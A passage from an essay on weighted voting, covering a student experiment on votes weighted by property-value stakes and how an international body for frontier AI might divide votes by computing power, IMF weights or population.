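Some students read that the project would lower the value of the nearest apartments by €20,000 and of others in the district by €2,000. Others read that apartments would rise in value, and a third group learned only where people lived. Dimdins and colleagues expected weighted votes to be more popular when people stood to lose, but found no significant difference between losses and gains. Both groups that saw amounts of money liked E more and B less than the third group did. These results give some support to Bengtson's view that gains and losses both count, though a study of this size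 could easily miss a small difference.

The popular schemes are far from proportional. The people next to the site had ten times as much money at stake as others in the district, but E gave them only one and a half times the votes, and it gave a vote to people with nothing at stake. Suppose 500 people live next to the site, 10,000 elsewhere in the district and 600,000 in the rest of the city. The 500 would have a third of the votes if votes were proportional to the money at stake, and about a quarter of 1 percent under E. The students may have liked E because it leaves nobody out, which resembles Bengtson and Nielsen's idea that everyone should have enough of a say. The students were also judging an imaginary building project, and none of them stood to lose influence.

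### What a body for frontier AI would count

A body that governed frontier AI could use existing records, such as those of investment, national income and computing power, to weight votes. The table shows how votes would divide if they followed population, the IMF's current weights, or rough shares of the computing power in large AI clusters in March 2025.

| Basis of votes | United States | China | Everyone else |
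|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| IMF weights | 16.5% | 6.1% | 77.4% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |

Computing power indicates who could train a dangerous system and, roughly, who would profit from it. If votes were based on computing power, the farmer's country might have none. The system would work like the first version of the Montreal Protocol, which gave the heaviest users of ozone-depleting chemicals the most say over limits on their use.

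IMF weights look much fairer, but the result would depend on which decisions needed the 85 percent majority. If a limit on training needed it, the United States could block any limit. If each training run needed it, the United States could block any run, and so could the seven countries that together have 15.4 percent of the votes.

Chambers like those of the Seabed Authority wouldn't necessarily help. An AI council could have seats for countries that make chips, countries that develop models and countries that mostly buy them, because these groups want different things. The danger of extinction is the same for all of them, so no separate group could be given seats to represent it. A council made up of special interests could therefore represent every other stake in frontier AI and leave out extinction.

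If everyone has roughly the same stake in avoiding extinction, a census is enough to distribute the votes on it, whereas land in the Tulare basin needed an assessor and IMF quotas need a formula with four parts. Getting governments to agree is much harder than counting stakes. Developing countries won their separate majority in the Montreal Protocol partly because India and China stayed out at first and could have gone on expanding their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals. By contrast, most countries have no frontier AI program that they could offer to stop.
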